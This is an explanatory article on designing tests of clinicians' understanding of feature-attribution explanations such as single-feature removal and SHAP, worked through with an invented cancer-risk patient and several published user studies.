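# Testing whether clinicians understand feature-attribution explanations of a model's predictions

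## What a feature attribution tells a clinician, and what understanding it means

Clinical prediction models use facts about a patient to make estimates, such as the chance that the patient has a particular cancer. Many are too complicated for a doctor to follow step by step, so developers attach explanations to their outputs. One common kind, the feature attribution, gives each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to one prediction. Features can include age, a symptom, or a laboratory value. To test whether clinicians understand such an explanation, researchers show it to them, ask questions with known answers, and count the correct responses.

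### One patient, six contributions

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented patient, Joyce Acorn, who is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has a body mass index (BMI) of 30.64. She visits her general practitioner after a month of indigestion. She also finds it harder to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer, a regression model that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors, estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) at 31.90%. The British guideline threshold for referring a patient with suspected cancer is 3%.

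QCancer uses fifteen features here. To measure how much each one contributed, the researchers compared Joyce with a baseline, a healthy 40-year-old woman who has a BMI of 25, does not smoke, and has none of the listed symptoms or conditions. Nine of Joyce's fifteen values match the baseline, so those nine features contribute nothing. The other six make up the explanation.

The simpler of the two methods in the study is single-feature removal, which the technical literature calls Occlusion-1. "Removal" is a slightly misleading word, since nobody deletes anything. The method sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest as they are, and records how far the prediction moves:

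$$\text{contribution of feature } i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

Here *x* stands for the patient's values and *f* for the model. The table gives the results for Joyce. The last column is calculated by subtraction from 31.9%.

| Feature | Joyce | Baseline | Contribution (percentage points) | Predicted risk after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | yes | no | +30.8 | 1.1% |
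| Age | 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | yes | no | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Smoking | heavy | non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| BMI | 30.64 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The contributions add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the risk they are meant to explain. The total is this high because the features reinforce one another in the model. For example, trouble swallowing adds far more to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old heavy smoker than to that of a healthy 40-year-old. Removing it therefore also removes the extra risk that comes from its combination with her age and smoking, and removing age or smoking counts that same extra risk again.

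SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, avoids this double counting. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Start with the baseline patient. Switch her features to Joyce's values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the prediction moves at each switch. Then do it again in every other possible order (with six features there are 720) and average the movements for each feature:

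$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[f(\text{earlier features and } i) - f(\text{earlier features})\big]$$

There are *d* features, and each stays at its baseline value until it is switched. The result, φ, is the feature's SHAP value.

A made-up model with two features shows how SHAP values differ from the results of single-feature removal. Suppose the baseline patient has a risk of 1%, difficulty swallowing alone raises it to 5%, older age alone raises it to 3%, and the two together raise it to 20%. Difficulty swallowing adds 4 percentage points if it is added first and 17 if it is added after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 10.5. Age adds 2 points or 15, so its SHAP value is 8.5. The two SHAP values sum to 19, the gap between 1% and 20%. Single-feature removal would give 17 and 15, which sum to 32. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*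 that removal is one term of the Shapley average, the one in which every other feature is already present.

SHAP values are convenient to present because they add up to a fixed total. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient with a 15% risk where the average is 10%. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medications take off 1, which accounts for the 5-point difference. The baseline in that example is the average patient, whereas Joyce's is a healthy woman of 40. Two SHAP charts can therefore look alike and still compare the patient with quite different people. If the QCancer researchers had chosen a healthy woman of 65 as the baseline, Joyce's age would have contributed zero under either method, with no change to the model or to Joyce.

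Joyce's SHAP chart showed the same six features, with difficulty swallowing at the top and BMI again the only one that lowered the risk, but the sizes of the attributions were very different. For other patients, the two methods can also rank the features differently.

Many other methods are similar to these two. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 of them into a single scheme, in which each method simulates the removal of features and then summarises the effect. One is LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the case and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the attributions. Integrated Gradients works differently and suits models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. It moves all the features together in a straight line from their baseline values to the patient's, and adds up along the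 way how strongly the output responds to each feature.

For scans and X-rays, the usual explanation is a heatmap, a coloured layer over the image that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists Grad-CAM as one of the most common ways to make one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where the image has been reduced to a rough grid, so the coloured patches are coarse.

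### Four things a clinician might understand

A doctor might understand Joyce's chart in any of four senses, and understanding it in one does not guarantee understanding it in the others.

The least demanding kind of understanding is seeing which bar is longest. On the removal chart, the longest bar is the one for difficulty swallowing, and a person who had never heard of QCancer could find it by reading the labels. Rago and colleagues asked participants for the most important feature mainly to check that they were paying attention.

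Knowing what the number means is harder. The 30.8 beside difficulty swallowing is how far the predicted risk would fall if that one entry changed from "yes" to "no". It isn't swallowing's share of the 31.9 total, though it is easy to misread that way because it would leave a plausible one point for everything else. Age has a value of 28.7, and the two together exceed the total. A SHAP value is closer to a share, but it is a share of the difference from the baseline patient, averaged over many hypothetical women who have some of Joyce's features and lack others. The text above the SHAP chart in the study described each percentage as "an indicative importance only aggregated over various combinations" of the other features' values, but a busy doctor might understandably skip it and go straight to the bars.

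A clinician may also want to know how the model would respond to a changed input. Joyce might ask what would happen to her estimate if she cut down to five cigarettes a day. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a doctor wants to know how a change in blood pressure would alter a prediction. Single-feature removal only changes each feature to its baseline value, so the chart shows what Joyce's estimate would be if she did not smoke, but not if she smoked five cigarettes a day. The doctor also can't combine two bars to find the effect of changing both features. Subtracting the bars for both swallowing and age from 31.9% would give Joyce a risk well below zero.

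SHAP values are an even worse guide to such changes, because each one blends many comparisons. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have interpreted an attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. No standard method supports that interpretation without strong extra assumptions. Günther and colleagues argue that when a model is complex enough, its attributions may not justify any intuitive interpretation, partly because the values can be unstable. If they are right, a clinician who fails to predict such a model's output from its SHAP chart has not necessarily misunderstood anything, because the chart may not contain the information needed.

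Being able to predict a model's output is also different from knowing how the model works. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, distinguish the two, following an earlier framework for explainable AI in medicine. A doctor answering an alarm in intensive care needs to see at once what drove the score, while a hospital team deciding whether to adopt the system needs to know how it combines its data. An attribution for one patient mostly helps the doctor.

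A clinician would probably most like to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and an attribution helps only indirectly with that. The contributions add up whether the prediction is good or bad. Suppose Joyce had had a normal endoscopy the week before. Her doctor would find that reassuring, but none of QCancer's fifteen features records it, so no bar on the chart would show that it was missing. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, count knowing what information an explanation lacks as part of comprehension, along with knowing what insight it offers.

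Sometimes an attribution does reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that some models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model looks accurate in testing but fails on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. If a heatmap highlighted the drain, a radiologist who knows what a drain is for would notice the problem.

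The opposite case, in which a clinician reads an explanation correctly and still comes away with misplaced confidence, is more troublesome. The review distinguishes a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. A heatmap centred on the tumour is plausible, but it may have little to do with the computation, and nobody can tell from the heatmap alone whether it is faithful.

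### Influence on the model is not a cause of disease

None of these four kinds of understanding amounts to knowing what made the patient ill. Difficulty swallowing has the longest bar on Joyce's chart, but it is a symptom. If she has cancer, the cancer is making it hard to swallow. Changing the entry to "no" would lower QCancer's estimate to 1.1% but would not affect a tumour. Smoking does cause cancers of this kind, yet its bar looks just like the bar for swallowing. A clinician needs medical knowledge to tell which is a cause and which is a consequence, because the chart doesn't show it.

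Similarly, Joyce's high BMI lowers her predicted risk by 2.2 points compared with a BMI of 25, but no sensible doctor would advise her to gain weight because of that.

Mistakes of this sort can be more serious. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a risk model, described by Caruana and co-workers in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively, which the model could not account for. A correct attribution for one of them would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. That would describe the model accurately and help anyone looking for its faults, but a reader who took it as a fact about asthma might send home a patient who needed intensive treatment.

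Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attributions themselves. In the lung cancer example in *Causal SHAP* (2025), ordinary SHAP distributes importance as though every feature led directly to the disease, even where one feature acts through another. The paper proposes inferring a causal diagram from the data and weighting the features accordingly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) works through a small diabetes problem with a known causal diagram, in which ordinary Shapley values make high values of one feature appear to count against diabetes, which would mislead anyone who lacks the diagram. Both methods need the diagram to be correct. Sarpong and Commey state that a causal reading needs a separate, explicit causal model. The charts shown to clinicians in user studies such as the QCancer one don't include a causal model.

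### Why clinicians ask for explanations

Feature attributions leave out a lot, but clinicians have told researchers they wanted them. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The intensive care doctors were asked to imagine an unexpected alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest. The emergency doctors were asked to imagine a patient who seemed generally well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

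The doctors wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They repeatedly asked which features led to a prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know where the model might fall short, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history, and they would accept an imperfect model if they could see why it performed badly. Several of them considered a statement of the model's certainty to be a kind of explanation, but a list of feature contributions doesn't include one.

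It was less clear how much detail to give. One senior intensive care doctor wanted "to know the equation to know what the weights are", but also said that too much detail would not help.

The researchers interviewed only ten people at one hospital, and they had picked doctors who already knew something about machine learning. None of the doctors was using the tools in question, so the interviews record what they expected to want. Later work has mostly built on these wishes without testing them again. Bakumenko and colleagues turn them into requirements for developers, quoting the same interviews. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives a similar list from the radiologist's perspective: patient safety, finding errors, trusting the system neither too much nor too little, and remaining accountable for the decision. A feature attribution partly meets the wish to see what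 drove a prediction. Knowing when to distrust the model, which the doctors also wanted, takes much more than correctly finding the longest bar on Joyce's chart.

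## Choosing the question to put to the clinician

A researcher who wants to know whether a doctor understands Joyce Acorn's chart can ask anything from which bar is longest to what the chart leaves out. Nearly every such question can be answered correctly without the understanding the researcher wants to test, and much of the work in writing a test goes into preventing that.

### Finding the longest bar

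"Which feature contributed most to Joyce's estimated risk?" is a very easy question, because the answer is printed beside the longest bar. A correct answer may not even show that the doctor looked at the chart. Joyce's top feature, difficulty swallowing, is a well-known warning sign of cancer of the gullet, and most GPs could name it without the chart. A patient whose top feature is medically unremarkable makes a better test case.

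Another remedy is to ask twice, before and after the explanation. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, did this with 49 people recruited online, most of them aged 30 or under. Each participant saw five patients. They first read details such as the patient's blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, and ticked the features they expected to influence a model's prediction of coronary heart disease. Then they saw the prediction with an explanation, and ticked again. The researchers compared the second set of ticks with an answer key:

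$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{features wrongly ticked or wrongly left blank}}{\text{all features}}$$

One explanation was a list of features ordered by SHAP value. The others were written rules from a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests. Participants saw either the single rule that applied to the patient or every rule that led to a high-risk result, and each kind came in an easier and a harder version.

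The average error was 0.07 for the easier single rule, 0.12 for the SHAP list, 0.13 for the harder single rule, and 0.19 and 0.30 for the two full sets of rules. Yet people rated all five explanations about equally understandable, between 0.66 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the highest rating to the explanation with the highest error. The SHAP list changed people's ticks the most, but that may only be because everyone saw it first.

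The errors are hard to interpret. The answer key for a single rule contained the features in that rule, while the key for a full set contained every feature in the tree, so a longer explanation also meant a longer task. For SHAP, only features with positive values counted, so a person who ticked Joyce's BMI would be wrong, although it does affect her estimate. In the harder versions, about half the participants or more left out features that the text introduced with "even if", as in a patient who is at high risk even if not a heavy smoker. It is not obvious to a lay reader that smoking influenced such a result. Participants also ticked features without ranking them, so a perfect score would not show that someone knew which feature mattered most.

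### When the removal question is only chart reading

The removal question is, "If one of Joyce's features changed to its baseline value and the rest stayed as they are, which one would change the estimate most?" A doctor looking at a single-feature-removal chart can answer it by picking the longest bar, because each bar shows the result of exactly that change. It is therefore equivalent to asking which bar is longest, although it sounds as if it requires some idea of how QCancer behaves. Asking for the top three features doesn't help, because difficulty swallowing, age and indigestion are the first three bars. A doctor who believes that the bars are shares of the total, or that they show what caused a tumour, will still get full marks.

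It can be impossible to tell from a SHAP chart which finding, if removed, would lower a patient's predicted risk most. Suppose a model adds 10 points to the risk if either or both of two blood tests are abnormal, and 4 points if the patient is over 60. For a 70-year-old with two abnormal tests, SHAP splits the 10 points between the tests, so the bars are 5, 5 and 4. Changing one test to normal doesn't lower the risk, because the other still adds the full 10 points. The right answer to the removal question is therefore age, which has the shortest bar. But a model that simply added 5, 5 and 4 points would produce the same bars, and the right answer would then be either blood test. The doctor can't tell from the chart which model produced it. A low score could result from the chart's limits, so the answer key has to come from the model itself.

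Researchers can make the removal question harder without changing the chart, for example by asking about direction: "Which feature would raise Joyce's estimate if it went to its baseline value?" The answer is BMI. A doctor could find it by recognising that removing a negative contribution raises the estimate, but could also just pick the only bar in a different colour.

Another option is to hide the chart just before asking the question. The doctor then can't look up the answer, but if the question is about the same patient, it mostly tests memory for a list of six items. Doctors who never see the chart are a useful comparison group because their answers show how well doctors can do with medical knowledge alone.

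Questions about pairs of features are better at exposing a misreading. In the blood-test example, changing either test alone has no effect, but changing both has an effect of 10 points, more than any other pair. A doctor who ranks features one at a time will miss that. Joyce's case doesn't suit a question about the most influential pair, because removing difficulty swallowing already brings her estimate down to 1.1%. A second feature can lower it by almost nothing, so several pairs come out nearly equal. It works better to ask about the size of the effect: "How far would the estimate fall if Joyce could swallow normally and were also 40: about 2 points, 31 points or 60 points?" The right answer is 31, but anyone who adds the two bars will choose 60. Some people will choose 31 just by noticing that a risk can't fall below zero, but they have still realised that the bars don't add up.

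The researcher can also ask the removal question about a new patient whose attribution chart the doctor hasn't seen. The doctor then has no bar to look up and needs some sense of how the model combines its features.

### Saying what a number means

A definition question tests the interpretation of the number directly. For Joyce it might be "What does the 30.8 beside difficulty swallowing mean?", with these options:

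- QCancer's estimate would be 30.8 points lower if Joyce swallowed normally and nothing else about her changed.
- Difficulty swallowing accounts for 30.8 of the 31.9 points, and the other features share the rest.
- Among patients who have difficulty swallowing, 30.8% have this cancer.
- Curing Joyce's difficulty swallowing would cut her chance of having cancer by 30.8 points.

The first option is correct. The other three describe a share, a frequency and a causal effect, and a sensible person might read any of these into the chart. Someone who did could still answer the removal question correctly.

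A doctor can get a multiple-choice definition question right by matching words. The text above Joyce's chart includes "with other features' values remaining unchanged", and a doctor who spots the same phrase among the options can choose it without understanding it. Rewording the correct option helps, and so does making the wrong ones equally long and careful. This is difficult with a SHAP chart, because an accurate definition has to mention an average over many combinations of features, and an option that technical stands out. Rago and colleagues used a definition question in the QCancer study.

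A doctor who chooses the right definition may still be unable to use it. A follow-up such as "Would the estimate fall below the 3% referral threshold if Joyce were 40?" checks this. The answer is no, because 31.9 minus 28.7 is 3.2, but a doctor might say yes because age has the second-longest bar.

### Predicting what the model will do

That follow-up is a small simulation question, a type that goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers were judging a model's interpretability by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments that could replace it. Some would use real experts doing their real work. Others would be cheaper, using lay people and simplified tasks, and they gave three examples of this kind.

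In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and choose the better one. This measures preference, and people can prefer an explanation they have misunderstood. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

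A forward simulation question for a GP might be: "Alan is 58 and doesn't smoke. He has lost weight and has abdominal pain. Will QCancer put his risk above or below 3%?" Joyce's chart is little help because she has neither symptom, so it has no bar for either. The GP would first have to study several patients' charts and form a general idea of how the model works. But if QCancer mostly agrees with doctors, a GP who ignores every chart and estimates Alan's risk from experience will often predict the model's answer correctly.

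The original counterfactual question for Joyce would be "What single change would bring her estimate below 3%?" The answer is normal swallowing, which again has the longest bar. It is usually better to specify the change and ask the clinician to predict the result, as in the question about being 40. Hase and Bansal (2020) made the same switch in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than people's suggestions for changes.

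Their experiment is still a good example of how to run such a test. They noticed that many explanations reveal the answer to a forward simulation question. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a case can read off the output. They therefore never tested participants on cases whose explanations the participants had seen. They also measured how well people predicted the model without explanations, and made everyone answer every question. They chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, which meant that a person who always gave the true answer would predict the model correctly only 50% of the time. The equivalent for QCancer would be to include plenty of patients whose estimates would surprise a GP.

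The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with either short film reviews, which a model had labelled positive or negative, or census-style records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's output and an edited version of the case. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the model's output for the original case and then with one.

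Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. On the income records, students predicted the model's output correctly 70.74% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11.25 ± 8.83 percentage points. No other method produced a clear gain on those records, and none of the five did on the film reviews, where accuracy without explanations was 62.67%. One clear gain in ten comparisons is modest evidence, but it is mildly encouraging for charts like Joyce's, because LIME is a feature attribution and the income records are more like a patient's list of features than the film reviews are.

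The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output, but their ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly. On the income records, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.6-percentage-point drop in correct predictions to a 5.3-point rise. Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, which they could not look at while predicting, so the forward test was partly a test of memory.

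A wrong prediction also has more than one possible cause. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that simulation tasks measure both whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether people can understand it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by inventing both the classifier and the explanations. They showed 200 people wiggly curves, each with a heatmap over the part that supposedly decided its class. A peak in that part meant class A, and a valley meant class B. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

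When the heatmap was in exactly the right place, people were correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shifted it so that only 70% of it covered the right part, the average fell to 54%. The drop was due to the worse explanation rather than to worse readers.

The same experiment shows that people can predict a model well without being able to describe it. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule about peaks and valleys. Nine described some other pattern, and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the curves were abstract and unfamiliar. Even so, a high score on a simulation test is weak evidence that a doctor could tell a colleague why the model produced its estimate.

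### Knowing what the chart leaves out

An explanation often lacks the information needed to answer a simulation question, though such questions usually assume it is there. A doctor should be able to tell when it is missing. A question about Joyce might be, "If she cut down to five cigarettes a day, QCancer's estimate would be below 20%. True, false, or impossible to tell from the chart?" The correct answer is "impossible to tell", because the chart only covers not smoking at all.

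Xuan and colleagues designed a study around this third answer. They asked 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, to judge statements about models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were logistic regressions and small decision trees, which were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that the explanations were accurate. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and, for each, judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not.

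One of the four explanations was a feature importance chart. Unlike Joyce's, it shows how much the model relies on each feature overall, not for one patient, and it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. When the chart gave enough information to judge a statement, 68% of answers were correct. It didn't give enough to judge a statement along the lines of "increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes", and most people failed to recognize this. The best result among the four explanations on such unanswerable statements was 39%, for a sentence describing a change that would reverse the prediction, and feature importance did significantly worse. People who fell for the unanswerable statement about feature importance were also more confident than those who didn't.

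Lay people seem to readily read more into an importance chart than it shows. The size of the effect is less certain, because each person judged only one statement per explanation that the explanation left unsettled, and the wording of that statement matters a lot. The claim about BMI and diabetes is also medically plausible, so some participants may have judged it as a fact about diabetes without consulting the chart. Clinicians, who know more medicine, might be even more tempted to do this.

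Participants can take a shortcut on questions like these by choosing "impossible to tell" whenever they are in doubt. Xuan and colleagues found little sign of this, since their participants chose that option for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, though it was correct for four. Mixing settled and unsettled statements is still a sensible precaution, because someone who always chose "impossible to tell" would get half of them wrong.

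It can be hard to agree on which statements an explanation settles. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tested written explanations by language models, describes a model that explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live for about 80 years. Annotators disagreed about whether a reader could use this explanation to predict the model's answer on whether turtles outlive sharks. Some thought so because the explanation implied a comparison of lifespans, while others thought not because it mentioned neither animal. The researchers chose a stricter test of whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and set aside the cases where it implied none.

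The same problem arises with the statement "Treating Joyce's indigestion would lower her chance of having cancer." A doctor could reasonably call it false, from medical knowledge, or say that the chart doesn't show whether it's true. The question needs to specify whether to answer from medical knowledge or from the chart alone, or the researcher will mark good doctors wrong.

Hase and Bansal left out an "impossible to tell" option because it would have made a method that explained only a few easy cases look better than it was. That makes sense for comparing explanation methods, but a test for clinicians should probably include the option. In a clinic, a doctor who guesses what the model would do is more worrying than one who admits that the chart doesn't show it.

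### Matching the question to the claim

The timing of a question also affects what it measures. In Wang and Yin (2021), *Are Explanations Helpful?*, participants judged 32 cases with a model's help before they answered any questions about the model. For each case they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, and then made a final decision. The exit survey tested their understanding of the model and separately asked how well they felt they understood it. Questions asked after many cases measure what people have learned about the model, whereas a question beside Joyce's chart measures how they read one explanation.

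Wang and Yin ran the experiment with 782 people predicting whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predicting the main type of tree in an area of forest. The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks, and the researchers linked this to how much people already knew about each subject. This is a good reason to test clinicians on clinical cases, even though lay people are much easier to recruit.

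For a single-feature-removal chart, a short test could combine a definition question, a question about a change where the longest bar isn't the right answer, and a statement that can't be judged true or false from the chart alone. It could also include a removal question as an attention check.

| Question type | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name the top feature | Clinicians can find the largest contribution on the chart | Whether they know what the number means |
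| Removal question beside a single-feature-removal chart | The same: they can find the longest bar | Whether they know what the number means |
| Removal question about pairs or a new patient | They have some grasp of how features combine in the model | Whether they relied on the explanation or on medical knowledge |
| Definition question | They can recognise the correct meaning of a contribution | Whether they can apply it to a patient |
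| Simulation question, new case | They can predict the model's output for patients like those in the test | Whether they know why the model gives that output |
| Simulation question, effect of a change | They can use the explanation to work out how the output would respond | Whether they can do so for changes of other kinds |
| Statement that the explanation doesn't settle | They recognise some limits of the explanation | Whether they would notice when a prediction is wrong |

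## Computing the correct answers: what it means to remove a feature

To compute the correct answer to a removal question, the researcher changes a feature, runs the model again and measures how far the estimate moves. The researcher must first choose the new value, decide whether to change one feature or several, and pick a scale for measuring the movement. Different choices can produce different answer keys for the same patient and model.

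Copying the correct answer from the explanation instead of computing it is a mistake when the question is about the model and the chart shows SHAP values. It is fine for checking whether people are looking at the screen. Rago and colleagues did this for their attention check, where the correct feature was the one with the largest value on whichever explanation the participant had just seen.

### A perfect reader who gets the answer wrong

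Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.30 for anyone who has sign A, sign B or both, and adds 0.10 for sign C. A patient with all three signs has a predicted risk of 0.40, and the baseline patient, who has none, has a predicted risk of zero. This is the same problem as the two interchangeable blood tests in the previous section, but here we work through every removal.

| Signs removed | Signs left | Risk | Change |
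|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | A, C | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | A, B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A and B | C | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A and C | B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B and C | A | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The SHAP calculation adds the signs to the baseline patient in each of the six possible orders. Sign A comes before B in three of them and raises the risk by 0.30 each time. In the other three, B has already raised the risk, so A adds nothing. Sign C adds 0.10 in every order.

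$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \frac{3 \times 0.30 + 3 \times 0}{6} = 0.15, \qquad \phi_C = \frac{6 \times 0.10}{6} = 0.10$$

The SHAP chart therefore has equally long bars for A and B and a shorter one for C. A doctor who reads the chart correctly and uses it to answer which single sign would change the risk most if removed will choose A or B. The right answer is C, so every doctor who answers this way will score zero.

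If the answer key were copied from the chart, the same hundred doctors would score 100%, and the researcher would report that they knew which sign the estimate depended on most. That would also be false, because removing A or B alone doesn't change the estimate. With either score, the researcher would miss the gap in the chart, and with the low score would also blame the doctors for it.

A single-feature-removal chart would lead the doctors to the right answer, because its bars would be 0, 0 and 0.10. But a doctor could easily conclude from it that A and B don't matter, when together they account for three quarters of the risk.

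### What to put in the feature's place

Most models can't run with a missing feature, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value. *A Hybrid Explainable AI Framework (HXAI) for Accurate and Interpretable Diagnosis* (Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues, 2025) presents an Alzheimer's model that uses the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of memory and thinking with a maximum score of 30. Low scores suggest dementia. If a patient scores 18, replacing that score with a healthy baseline, which might be 29, would probably lower the predicted chance of Alzheimer's a great deal. The median at a memory clinic might be 22, which would lower it much less. Zero, which Sarpong and Commey list as a common default, would make the patient look far more ill.

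Al-bakri and colleagues checked their SHAP explanations with removal-based tests and reported an "explainability accuracy" of 83.61%. Readers can interpret that percentage only if they know what values replaced the removed features.

Replacing a feature with a healthy value suits most questions for clinicians, because they already think about how much lower the estimate would be without a given finding. Replacing it with the population median instead compares the patient with a typical one. The two methods agree for a rare symptom, since the median patient doesn't have it, but they may differ for a common condition. If most patients in a clinic have high blood pressure, the median value is "yes", so removing high blood pressure from a patient who has it changes nothing.

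Resampling avoids relying on one reference patient. The researcher replaces the patient's value for the feature with those of many other patients in turn, runs the model each time and averages the results. But the doctor then has to imagine an average over hundreds of substitutions, which is much harder than imagining a patient who can swallow normally.

Some models accept missing values, and marking a feature as missing comes closest to the everyday meaning of "removed". But the absence of a test result can also affect the prediction. Doctors tend to order a blood lactate when they suspect that a patient is seriously ill, so a model may learn that patients without a result usually do well. Removing the result would then lower the estimated risk partly because the patient would look like one whose doctors weren't worried enough to order the test.

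Any of the three replacement methods can create an impossible patient. If someone's blood pressure is 190 over 120, replacing only the upper figure with a healthy 118 puts it below the lower one, which can't happen in a living person. The model will still produce an estimate, but it has never had to be accurate for such a patient. Resampling can also produce this combination, because many other patients have an upper figure below 120.

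Impossible patients also affect SHAP values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, considered two features that are always equal in real data. The usual way of calculating SHAP values combines one feature's value from one case with the other's value from another case, so the result depends partly on the model's output when the two features differ. A developer could change the SHAP values by changing those outputs, without changing the prediction for any real case.

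One remedy is to draw replacement values only from patients who resemble this one in their other features. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional approach and note that it gives the same results as ordinary replacement only when the features are independent. The conditional approach keeps the patients realistic, but it no longer isolates how the model uses a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which conditional SHAP gave large attributions to completely irrelevant features. This can happen when an irrelevant feature is correlated with one the model uses.

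For an answer key, it is usually simpler to keep a healthy baseline and check that each altered patient is possible before using the question. Joyce's six removals all pass this check. For example, a 40-year-old with her symptoms would be unusual but possible.

### Removing features one at a time or together

Changing both blood pressure figures at once avoids the impossible patient. It also deals with features that can stand in for each other, as A and B do. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a test removes such features one after another, the first one removed will wrongly appear useless. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a feature can be weak on its own but decisive in combination, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes.

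Computing the effect of every pair takes little computation, since Joyce's six features make 15 pairs and all fifteen of QCancer's features make 105. But a doctor can't reasonably compare 105 options, so it is better to group features that belong together medically, such as the two blood pressure figures, or to offer a short list of pairs.

In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) look instead for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a model's diagnosis whatever the values of all the others, and apply this method to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health. Their method concerns a yes-or-no decision, which can change the answer to a question about removing a feature.

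Suppose the model with signs A, B and C recommends referral whenever the risk is at least 0.30. The smallest sets of signs that guarantee a referral are A alone and B alone. Sign C is in neither set, so it is irrelevant to the decision by Sonna and Grastien's definition, although it is the right answer to the question about risk. Removing any one sign would not change the referral, but removing both A and B would. The question therefore has to specify whether it is about the risk or the recommendation.

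### Percentage points or log-odds

Joyce's removal values add up to about 108 points, far more than her risk of 31.9%, because her features reinforce one another. In the example with signs A and B, either sign can replace the other, so the values from removing each one alone add up to only 0.10, when the risk is 0.40.

Some of this depends on the scale. Logistic regression, a standard method for building clinical risk models, adds up its features' effects as log-odds and converts the total to a probability at the end. For a probability *p*,

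$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the model has no interaction terms, a feature adds the same amount of log-odds whatever the patient's other features are. With the same baseline patient, SHAP and single-feature removal then give identical values on the log-odds scale and differ only when the researcher measures the change in probability.

Joyce's removal values can be converted from the risks that remain after each removal:

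| Feature removed | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.793 | 3.73 |
| Age | 28.743 | 2.67 |
| Indigestion | 22.111 | 1.46 |
| Smoking | 17.675 | 1.04 |
| Loss of appetite | 11.287 | 0.59 |
| BMI | −2.164 | −0.10 |

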